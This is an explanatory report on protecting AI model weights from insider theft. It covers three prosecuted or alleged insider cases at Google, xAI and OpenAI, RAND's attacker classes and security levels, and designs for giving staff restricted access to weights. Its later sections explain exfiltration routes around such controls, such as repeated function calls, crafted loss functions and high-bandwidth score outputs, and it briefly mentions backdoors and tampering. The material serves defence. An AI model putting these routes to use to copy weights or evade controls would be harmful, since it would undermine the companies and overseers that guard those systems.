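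Leverage and approved access do not require a disloyal employee, so even the most careful screening of staff would not stop them. Loyalty also protects less than it seems to against the other methods, because a recruiter can hide who he works for, which is known in intelligence work as a false flag. An agent of a hostile state can pose as an official of the employee's own government, a journalist or a campaigner for AI safety, and ask for help with something the employee already believes in.

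A researcher who thinks her company is hiding a dangerous result might refuse a large bribe and then give documents to a supposed watchdog for free. A patriotic engineer might help a man who claims to be investigating foreign spies. Both would believe they were doing the right thing, so questions about their loyalty would reveal nothing. Many people join AI companies because of strong views about what the technology will do to the world, and a recruiter can appeal to any of those views.

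### Linwei Ding at Google

Three people accused of taking secrets from leading American AI companies have received most of the attention, and a jury has convicted only one of them. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software in its supercomputing data centres.

According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said that Ding uploaded this information to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded it to his own computer. The first indictment cited more than 500 files, and a later one cited more than 1,000.

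Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) reports that the files Ding took included detailed designs for Google's own AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train a large model. The listed material was plans for the machines that produce weights and did not include a trained model. Prosecutors said the files let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer.

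While still at Google, he was building a career in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a young company called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer, and that in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. According to a Zhisuan document cited in the indictment, the company had experience with Google's computing platform and only needed to copy and upgrade it. Prosecutors said that he told Google about neither company, and that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his ID card to make it appear that he was at the office.

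According to McConnell, prosecutors indicated at the trial that Google had noticed unusual activity and reported it. Even so, the uploads had gone on for nearly a year. Ding was arrested in March 2024, about 22 months after the first upload.

In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions remained. Some later news reports, including NDTV's, still say he was convicted of stealing on behalf of China, which is no longer accurate.

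Each count of trade-secret theft carries up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

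The sentence is light compared with what the information might have been worth to a new company, so it may not deter others much. In October, the United States added to the consequences of the theft by imposing sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

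### Xuechen Li and xAI

xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, on 28 August 2025. He had joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. According to the complaint, as quoted by PPC Land, he had access to components across all of xAI's technology. The company alleges that he uploaded confidential data to personal storage on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned to take a job at OpenAI.

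Li had also sold about $7 million of xAI shares three days before he left, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI says that when it confronted him, he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to conceal the theft. Such an admission would be strong evidence, but this is xAI's description of it.

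At a hearing in September 2025, Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order against his client, but was concerned that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) says Li is accused of stealing xAI's "entire code base". Source code would show a competitor how xAI builds and runs its models, but it is separate from the weights.

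xAI's suit against OpenAI failed twice, in February and June 2026, and Judge Lin did not allow a third attempt. She found that the accusations would not be enough even if they were true, so she did not have to decide whether they were. The result therefore says nothing either way about Li's own conduct. heise online's *AI secrets* reported in June that xAI's suit against him and an FBI investigation were both still open.

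If xAI is right about the date, Li copied what he wanted in a day. Ding uploaded files over nearly a year, so Google had much longer to notice.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found a thumb-sized recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI worked out that it had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

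Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there, but security cameras filmed him near it on several dates. His job gave him access to the building, and he is accused of bugging the room himself. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders used the room for their own meetings and to brief government officials. OpenAI says it used AI to identify him. Prosecutors say he asked an AI chatbot for help building a recorder that would start when people spoke.

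The recording may have started well before that device was installed. Prosecutors said in November that they had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, some of which Alfozan had uploaded to Dropbox. According to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, prosecutors also said he had used AI to make transcripts and had named the files after their contents. His phone held images of a document marked confidential about a "strategic partnership".

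A court filing also describes contacts in Saudi Arabia. NDTV reports that Alfozan was regularly in touch with a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture there. He had also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to identify OpenAI officials likely to meet Saudi ministers. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the United States in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

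Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him only with illegally intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that the government had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

In November prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for another country's government on Alfozan's part. But at a hearing on 24 November they said his computer had held trade-secret material. Both statements can be true, since an engineer may have such material for his work. Judge Alex Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," and agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Tse had refused bail in October because he thought Alfozan might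 flee.

The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, as saying that most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory". The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. Until then, Alfozan's motive is only alleged, and it would be premature to call him a recruited insider. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights.

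### Reported approaches by spies

Mint opens its report on espionage at AI companies with a scenario that OpenAI presents to staff in training sessions. In it, a spy who keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground with a child tries to befriend an OpenAI employee and asks about the employee's work. Mint gives no name, date or country, so the story shows what OpenAI worries about but is weak evidence that the encounter took place.

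OpenAI has also told employees that competitors and governments might offer them money, listen to them in cafes or try to seduce them. Staff at Anthropic and Google have heard similar warnings. In one of OpenAI's examples, spies sent a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia, then a red-haired woman when he turned the first one down, and finally a young man. The company advises staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to use screen covers on public transport, which would make them a little harder for strangers to identify.

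The Saudi royal's attempt to hire Alfozan is better documented, because it appears in a court filing, but also more ambiguous. People in the AI industry often get job offers, and a new venture may just want good engineers. Rongshu's offer to Ding was ambiguous in the same way. An offer from abroad can be ordinary hiring, a reward for stolen information or an early step in recruiting a source, and the employee may not know which.

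Employers couldn't feasibly investigate every foreign job offer their staff receive, and trying to would teach staff to keep quiet about them.

### How much the record can tell us

None of the three cases is a known theft of frontier model weights. Ding took documents about infrastructure, xAI accuses Li of taking code, and the government says Alfozan recorded conversations. Files like these fit easily into personal cloud storage, whereas a frontier model may take up terabytes. The cases are good evidence that people inside leading AI companies have the opportunity to take valuable secrets, and in Ding's case the willingness, but poor evidence about whether such people could get the weights out. Still, knowing how the data centres work or what executives say in private would help someone planning to steal weights.

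The sample is also small, and it is biased because it contains only people whom someone noticed and reported. If companies detect and disclose half of all insider thefts, three known cases would mean six in total. If they detect and disclose one in 20, the total would be 60. Watt told Mint that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there", which would put the share detected and disclosed at about one in seven. He gave no data for this, and nobody seems to have any.

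Some kinds of insider are probably much easier to detect than others. Ding uploaded files to his own account on his employer's cloud service, and the device at OpenAI was in a room that people used. A recruited administrator who quietly weakened one setting and left an outsider to do the copying would be much harder to find. None of the reported allegations in the three cases involves coercion or someone who was already a spy when hired. Such insiders may be rare at AI companies, or they may be good at avoiding detection.

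Companies also differ in how willing they are to report what they find, and cases that end in a quiet dismissal don't enter the record. In February 2026 prosecutors unsealed charges against two former Google engineers and the husband of one of them, all Iranian nationals. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) explains that the case concerns a chip for Google's Pixel phones, so it doesn't involve model weights. But McConnell notes that, as with Ding, the authorities acted on a prompt report of suspicious activity. Google might have two cases because it has more thieves than its competitors, or simply because it has more employees, better monitoring or a greater readiness to call the police.

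Investigators' attention can distort the record further. Mint reports that several officials in the Trump administration see employing Chinese nationals at technology companies as a security weakness. If investigators look harder at one group of employees, they will find more cases in it, whatever the true rates are.

The rate of insider theft at AI companies is therefore unknown, but even a very low rate matters when many people have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can reach the weights has a 1 in 5,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,500 such people, the chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 26% a year. With 100 people, it is about 2%. A company can't measure each person's probability of attempting theft and may not be able to change it much, but it can decide how many people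 have access.

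## What do the graded security levels require?

How tightly a company should restrict access to its weights depends partly on whom it wants to stop. Precautions that defeat a hobbyist will hardly slow down an intelligence agency, but a company doesn't need the stricter ones that might stop an agency if nobody powerful wants its model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report that identified the 38 attack vectors, sorts attackers into five classes and describes a security level for each.

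General frameworks for computer security have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation decide what it needs. RAND considered that reasonable when an organisation risks only its own money. But without a shared scale, two companies can promise strong security and mean very different things, and outsiders cannot tell which would stop a spy.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacity categories and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each category describes a single operation, rather than a person or a country, by the number of people involved, their time and budget, and the tools and access they start with.

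An OC1 operation involves roughly one person with limited professional knowledge of security, who has several days and up to $1,000. OC2 involves one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 involves ten experienced professionals with several months, $1 million and a stock of tools from earlier attacks. At OC4, 100 people spend a year and $10 million, and a state helps them by providing legal cover or intercepting communications. RAND thinks the leading countries can each run more than 100 such operations a year. An OC5 operation involves 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public, so even the most capable states run only a handful.

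Insiders are in OC3, alongside crime syndicates. Insiders have much less money and skill than a syndicate, but they start with access that a syndicate would have to gain. Each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it, so a state's operation may also use an insider.

### From interviews to scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers. Only two specialised in insider threats, although the experts generally considered insiders a significant source of risk.

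RAND asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of operation was to succeed with each attack vector. A 1 means a chance of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and a 5 means more than 80%. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The scores also account for attackers who could use a method but would find it too costly or risky.

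The experts saw draft scores, objected to some of them and argued about them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, usually the ones they thought RAND had wrong. The final scores are therefore a rounded judgement of where opinion lay, and a difference of one point may not mean much. For the five human-intelligence vectors they are:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
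|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Blackmailing or threatening an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Putting pressure on the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Misusing access the company has granted | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A control is first required at the lowest security level, from SL1 to SL5, whose attacker scores above 1 on the vector that the control guards against. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so measures against it belong in SL3. Placing a spy as a job candidate or pressuring the company through an investor first becomes feasible at OC4, so investor vetting appears at SL4.

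The number of scores above 1 shows how much the rule requires at each level. Ten vectors are feasible for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase is at OC3, the class that includes insiders. OC5 adds only a military takeover of the site, so the rule explains very little of what SL5 adds. The strongest attackers mostly use the same methods as ordinary state operations but succeed more often. RAND also adjusted the levels in repeated consultations with the experts to account for how controls interact and the need for several layers in case one fails.

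The rule can understate risk because a score of 1 covers any chance of success from zero to 20%. If ten attackers independently try a method with a 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, yet the method still counts as infeasible for that class under the rule. The chance of theft would be lower, since success with the method is only a step towards the weights. But a company that attracts many attackers may need some controls earlier than the rule suggests.

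### The five levels

The levels are cumulative: a company at SL4 should already have everything in SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Basic access control, multifactor login, regular software updates, introductory training for staff | None specified |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, monitoring of copies, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | None specified |
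| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, restricted software for using the weights, multiparty authorisation, an insider threat programme | Two |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, vetting of investors | Four |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, software and hardware only from in-house or extremely reliable sources | Eight |

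RAND considered five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public access through the company's servers, and copies that customers run on their own premises. Weak security in any one of them gives an attacker an easier path to the same weights.

SL1 mostly requires using modern cloud services sensibly, and RAND warns that it stops only trivial attacks. SL2 requires applying good industry practice everywhere.

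RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2, although it considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Some SL2 measures, such as monitoring copies of the weights and logging sensitive actions, would hinder an insider. But a company could implement every SL2 measure and still be unable to stop a researcher with permission to read the weights from copying them.

SL3 is the first level that should stop insiders. It includes multiparty authorisation, which means at least two people must approve a sensitive action, and an insider threat programme, which combines screening, training, reporting, monitoring and response. The company also gives fewer people access to the weights, and those who keep it use a restricted interface that makes copying harder. These measures also help against outsiders, because someone who takes over an employee's account can do no more than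 the employee could.

At SL4, the critical protections have to be built into specialised hardware, because RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware to provide them. The weights should be processed with confidential computing, which keeps data inside protected chips so that even administrators should be unable to read it. The security team must have the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want.

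SL5 requires a company to give up much convenience and reliability. The company may not keep a backup method of retrieving its encryption keys, since an attacker could use it too. If the live service breaks, engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network to find the fault. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get personal protection, presumably because an attacker who can't reach the weights may target these people instead.

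The number of required layers doubles from two at SL3 to four at SL4, and again to eight at SL5. With more layers, each one can be less reliable. Suppose a company wants to keep an attacker's chance of getting down one path to 1%. If the layers are independent, two are enough when each fails 10% of the time, four when each fails about 32% of the time, and eight when each fails about 56% of the time. RAND publishes no such failure rates, but it gives a similar reason for the extra layers. It argues that states know of many unreported software flaws, so any one layer may turn out to be useless against a state.

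Against an insider, the count holds only if no one person controls several of the layers.

### Turning descriptions into controls

The 2024 lists use short labels such as "insider threat program", which a company could interpret loosely. Two documents from 2026 are much more specific, and both build on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

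RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) adapts 262 controls from the catalogue to protect weights against organised crime and insiders. It addresses 31 highly feasible attack vectors, close to the 29 that scored above 1 for OC3 two years earlier. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months, though this is a planning estimate and a company with many old systems might well take longer. Even so, the estimate suggests that a company could protect its weights against ordinary insiders within a normal corporate budget cycle.

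SL5 takes longer because some of it requires constructing buildings and designing chips. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) concentrate on the requirements that a company has to begin years in advance. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The first draft appeared in March 2026. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026) was updated in June and contains 43 controls in ten families.

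The SL5 draft has 43 controls, compared with 262 for SL3, because it covers only what takes longest to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues expect a company to adopt most of the controls in existing high-security standards as well, so the lower count does not mean that SL5 is simpler.

Their design puts everything that can read the protected models into "weight enclaves" inside a larger company network with no connection to the outside world. Each enclave must be in a single building and can run only code the company has tested and digitally signed. Researchers test new code elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments. The buildings follow ICD 705, the American standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no wireless devices and generally no windows.

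The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they may not be there alone. The draft offers this as its closest private-sector approximation to government security clearances, and lists whether it would be good enough as an open question.

Another open question is how to train a model across several sites. Developers may want to do this when no single site has enough chips or electricity, but the draft caps the data that can leave an enclave over a network. Anything above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may make some kinds of training infeasible. They ask for better ideas, and for evidence on whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state.

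The SL5 Task Force aims to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them activate it within six months of deciding to. This may be too late for a company close to automating its own AI research, which is the situation the task force is most concerned with. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and says that on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI research has been automated.

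### Whether anyone can reach SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It believed that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the required equipment also did not exist. RAND wanted someone to develop a device that could hold the weights and run the model without releasing the file, much as existing security modules do with encryption keys.

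Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers a design for SL5 facilities that an organisation could build today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important components meet their specifications.

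This is real progress on a narrower problem, because the facilities run finished models and do not train new ones. They have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND also calls for detailed design and prototyping, so the claim that they would stop a top-priority state operation is still untested. A company that retrains its models constantly and serves the public over the internet could not move its whole business into such a building. Its researchers would still need to work with the weights somewhere else, where many of its insiders are.

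Several of these authors think companies will need government help. RAND expected in 2024 that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Gekker and colleagues go further and argue that only a government has the necessary powers, for example to provide counterintelligence support against foreign infiltration. They add that the market gives companies too little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits the country as a whole. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. Like the task force, he wants the United States to have the option of SL5 if it becomes strategically important, rather than to impose it now.

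The argument about powers seems strongest for personnel, because a company can't check whether a job applicant appears in an intelligence agency's files. It is weaker for the isolated networks and secure buildings, which Thiergart and colleagues expect private companies to build themselves.

### Levels for know-how and tampering

The 2024 levels protect only against the theft of weights, but the insiders in the known cases took, or are accused of taking, other things. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five classes of attacker to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. According to work it cites, improvements of this kind halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Someone who steals the latest techniques can therefore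 save a great deal of computing power, even without the weights.

The framework lists 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Its main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people or systems hold all of it. This begins at ISL2 and becomes stricter at each level. ISL3 adds a formal insider programme, and the two highest levels may restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

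The experts in this study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. But for weights, bribery scored only 1 for the two weakest classes. The difference makes sense because a useful technique may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and an employee can reveal it at a conference without meaning harm.

The insight levels apply in addition to suitable security for the weights, since access to the weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind them. But the two levels need not match. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. Saying only that the company "is at level 4" would hide that difference.

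Attackers may also want to change a model rather than copy it. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report about hidden backdoors and secret loyalties in AI systems, uses the SL4 and SL5 attacker classes to define levels of protection against tampering. It recommends that NIST develop voluntary standards on this basis. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent tampering, because an insider who can't get a large file out of the building might still be able to alter it.

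### Why insiders fit badly on one scale

RAND puts both disgruntled researchers and crime syndicates in OC3 because a robust defence against either requires a comparable investment. A researcher may have permission to read the weights but no accomplices, special tools or money, whereas a syndicate has all of those but no permission. RAND acknowledges that the measures needed against them only partly overlap, and SL3 includes both sets.

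This makes SL3 a sensible target, but not a very informative description of a company's security. A company with excellent defences against outsiders but poor internal controls gets the same grade below SL3 as a company with the opposite problem, although the first should worry about its staff and the second about hackers.

The scores obscure the same difference, because each one describes whichever member of the class is best at that attack. The OC3 score of 4 for bribery presumably reflects a syndicate that can spend $1 million, while the score of 3 for direct physical access to sensitive systems may reflect an employee with a badge. Readers can't tell from the table alone what a single dishonest employee could do.

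A bigger difficulty is the insider who works for a capable state. RAND classifies operations, so an employee given money and tools by a foreign intelligence service is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, while the same employee acting alone is in OC3. The two look alike to the company because they have the same job and access. A company at SL3 should be able to stop an employee acting alone, but it has no assurance of stopping one backed by a state.

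A company also can't expect to find out whether an insider means to help a foreign government. Linwei Ding's trial left this in doubt even though the court had access to his files and correspondence, so a security team is unlikely to work it out from a few unusual downloads. A developer that takes state espionage seriously should probably plan its insider controls at SL4 or above, rather than assume that SL3 has solved the insider problem.

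The boundaries between the classes may also have moved since 2024, because RAND defined them by people, time and money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the AI Security Institute's hardened network cost $168, well within the $1,000 budget of an OC1 amateur. The test left out safeguards and human defenders, so it does not show that every amateur can match a crime syndicate, but it suggests that the scores for the weaker classes are now too low.

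RAND expected some of this. It marked seven attack vectors that could change very rapidly, including social engineering and password cracking. The seven did not include finding new software flaws, which frontier models have since become good at.

### The dispute over state-proof security

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, and they argued about details at SL3. They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, in which case the two highest levels would add expense and inconvenience without adding protection. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If so, a company could go through all the disruption of SL5 and still lose its weights to the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

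Public evidence can't settle this. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Failed attacks also tend to stay secret, so there is no reliable success rate for testing either view.

The scores give the pessimists some support. An isolated network is central to SL5, but the experts gave OC5 operations a 4 for getting digital access to such a network, which means a 60% to 80% chance of success. All five human-intelligence vectors score 5, though these scores are for an average technology company and do not show how well the SL5 measures would work against bribery or a planted employee. Together, the scores do show that an isolated network should not be the only protection for the weights against a leading state.

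A commercial model also needs an outgoing connection for its answers. An attacker with years to spare can target that connection, the hardware suppliers and the maintenance staff at the same time.

The best argument for SL5 is its modest standard, which is lower than people often assume. Systems at SL1 to SL4 should "likely" stop the attackers each level is meant for, but at SL5 RAND asks only for a system that someone could plausibly claim would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Such a system can still be worth having because even those states can run only a handful of these operations, so a company that forces them to use one has made theft rarer and more expensive.

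However, "most" is a weak standard when a single theft is permanent. If a system stops 80% of top-priority operations and three states each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The definition also doesn't specify how long the system must resist attack. And a state could spend more than $1 billion to steal a model it thinks will decide a war.

RAND also cautions that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. Companies will find it significantly harder to protect their weights if their own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home. A government that can order a company to give it access does not need to defeat the eight layers of security.

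The experts argued most about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration or company culture. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, perhaps to a few dozen or fewer. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They were just as divided over limits on outgoing data, which some called extremely useful and others called ineffective and harmful to normal work. More restrictive interfaces could reduce the conflict.

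Experts strongly agreed on two points, which hold whether or not SL5 is achievable. Many independently stressed the importance of modern, well-run basic infrastructure, without which a security team can't see what is happening or enforce anything else. They also saw confidential computing as the most promising next step, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

### A level is not a certificate

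RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and meant them to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. The warning matters because a company can implement every measure listed for a level and still not stop the attacker that level is meant to stop. RAND gives the example of a system with comprehensive security but one less secure copy of the weights, from which a thief can still steal the full set.

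The opposite can happen too if a company meets the same goal in a way that is not on the list. RAND therefore suggests using the lists mainly to find areas where a company consistently falls short of what experts expect. It also advises getting the controls of one level to work well before investing in the next. A company that expects to need a higher level soon should still start early on anything that takes years, such as a new data centre.

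Testing whether someone can steal the weights gives better evidence of security than a completed checklist. At SL3, the company hires an elite outside team, gives it substantial funds and access to designs and code, and has it test insider threats as well as outside ones. At SL4, the company regularly tries to steal its own weights, using automated and manual attempts. However, a team's failure after two months is only weak evidence that a state would fail if it kept trying for years.

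The 2026 documents move the levels closer to a standard, in spite of the warning. An auditor can record which of the 262 controls are in place, which would be difficult with the short labels of 2024. That should make it harder for a company to exaggerate its security. It also tempts managers to reject a measure as too disruptive, adopt a weaker one and call it equivalent, as often happens when organisations have to meet a standard. The wording of SL5 already leaves some room for this. RAND requires a "completely isolated" network but also lists strict limits on its external connections, so a company under commercial pressure could allow a great many connections and still consider them strictly limited.

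## How can staff use the weights without being able to copy them?

A company can reduce insider risk by giving fewer people access to the weights. Suppose each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance of being malicious. The chance that at least one of them is malicious is then about 2% for 20 people, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. As long as the chance per person is low, cutting access from 100 people to 20 removes about four-fifths of this risk.

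RAND limits three kinds of access to the weights at SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much output they get, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Customers and most employees don't need any of this access because they only send the model text and read its answers. Outside services get no access to the weights, and staff must renew their permissions periodically.

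If the three groups don't overlap, 170 people have special access. If each has a 0.1% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one of them is malicious is about 16%. Cutting the number to the low tens, which RAND's experts debated, would lower that chance to around 3%. These figures justify a drastic cut only if everyone with access could take the file. An employee who can use the weights but can't get them out adds much less risk, so a company may gain more by changing the kind of access people have than by removing people.

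At SL3, even authorised staff are not allowed to open the weights file directly. They work through an interface, which is software that accepts only certain instructions and returns only certain results. RAND offers three designs: reviewed functions, free use with a limit on output, and an isolated room. A company can use different designs for different people and add its own, but staff must reach every copy of the weights through one of them.

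Companies can't meet that condition while copies of the weights are scattered across different machines. In *Security* (2025), Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, told a conference that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. Keeping weights on a laptop violates even SL2, which allows them only on servers.

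### Reviewed functions

The narrowest design keeps the weights on a server and lets people call only functions that the security team has checked. The public service's function takes text and returns either the model's next token or its scores for all possible next tokens. Trusted researchers also get a pair of functions for reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning. The first takes the numbers that represent a piece of text and returns the output of the model's last layer. The second takes the gradient of the error with respect to that output, meaning how the error changes as the output changes, and returns the gradient with respect to the input.

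A function that looks harmless can still let a thief copy the whole model. RAND's simplest example is a function that returns the weight at a given position. A single weight is useless to a thief, but a program can call the function for every position in turn. At a million calls a second, it would read a trillion weights in less than 12 days.

RAND warns that an engineer could also easily extract the weights if allowed to choose the loss function, the formula that reduces a model's performance to a single number during training. The number is supposed to measure error, but someone who writes the formula can make it carry other information. Reviewers therefore have to consider what a function would reveal over all the calls a person could ever make, which is much harder than checking that it doesn't copy the file.

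Even a model's ordinary answers may reveal something about its weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) cites earlier research that recovered the exact last layer of a model using only the access a customer has. That layer is a small part of a large model, so recovering it is far from stealing all the weights, but it shows that a reviewed function can leak more than its designers intended. At SL4, RAND would add small random changes to the outputs, though it considers this measure less reliable than most of the others because the field is so new.

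A function that returns scores releases far more data than one that returns tokens. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, estimate that one token can carry at most about 17 bits when a model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens. If the function instead returned a two-byte score for each of those tokens, every step would release about 200 KB, nearly 100,000 times as much. A security team that wants to limit how much data leaves the secure environment should presumably keep the full scores inside it.

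Reviewed functions suit a public service, which repeats the same operations, better than they suit research, because researchers often don't know in advance what they will want to measure. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, give full access to the weights and so don't fit any of its three designs.

### Any code, but limited output

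A more flexible design lets approved researchers run any code they like on the weights inside a secure server, while an output rate limit restricts how much data can leave. In RAND's example, the server has one connection that only takes in code and data, and another that only sends out results, at no more than 400 KB an hour. That is enough for more than 100 pages of plain text, so a researcher can still get test scores or a chart.

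The limit on outgoing data makes larger models harder to steal. If only 10 GB leaves a server, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB through it, however clever the code. The security team has to be sure it has found every way data can leave the server, but it doesn't have to understand every program that researchers run, as it would with reviewed functions.

### An isolated room

For work that needs both free use of the weights and a lot of output, RAND suggests a computer or network with no connection to anything else. Engineers may run any code and read unlimited output on the screen. The company disables USB ports, Bluetooth and other external connections, and guards make sure no electronic device enters or leaves the room.

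The protection depends on people being able to carry out very little information in their heads or on paper. A 1 TB model stored at 16 bits per weight has 500 billion weights. Even if a thief could write each weight as a single character, at 3,000 characters per page, the copy would fill about 167 million pages.

A smuggled memory card changes the result, since one the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. The room's security therefore depends on the search at the door, and RAND expects it to get harder to ensure that people aren't carrying digital technology. It calls the approach promising for the most flexible work, but more expensive than the others and difficult to extend to many people.

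### How long a theft would take

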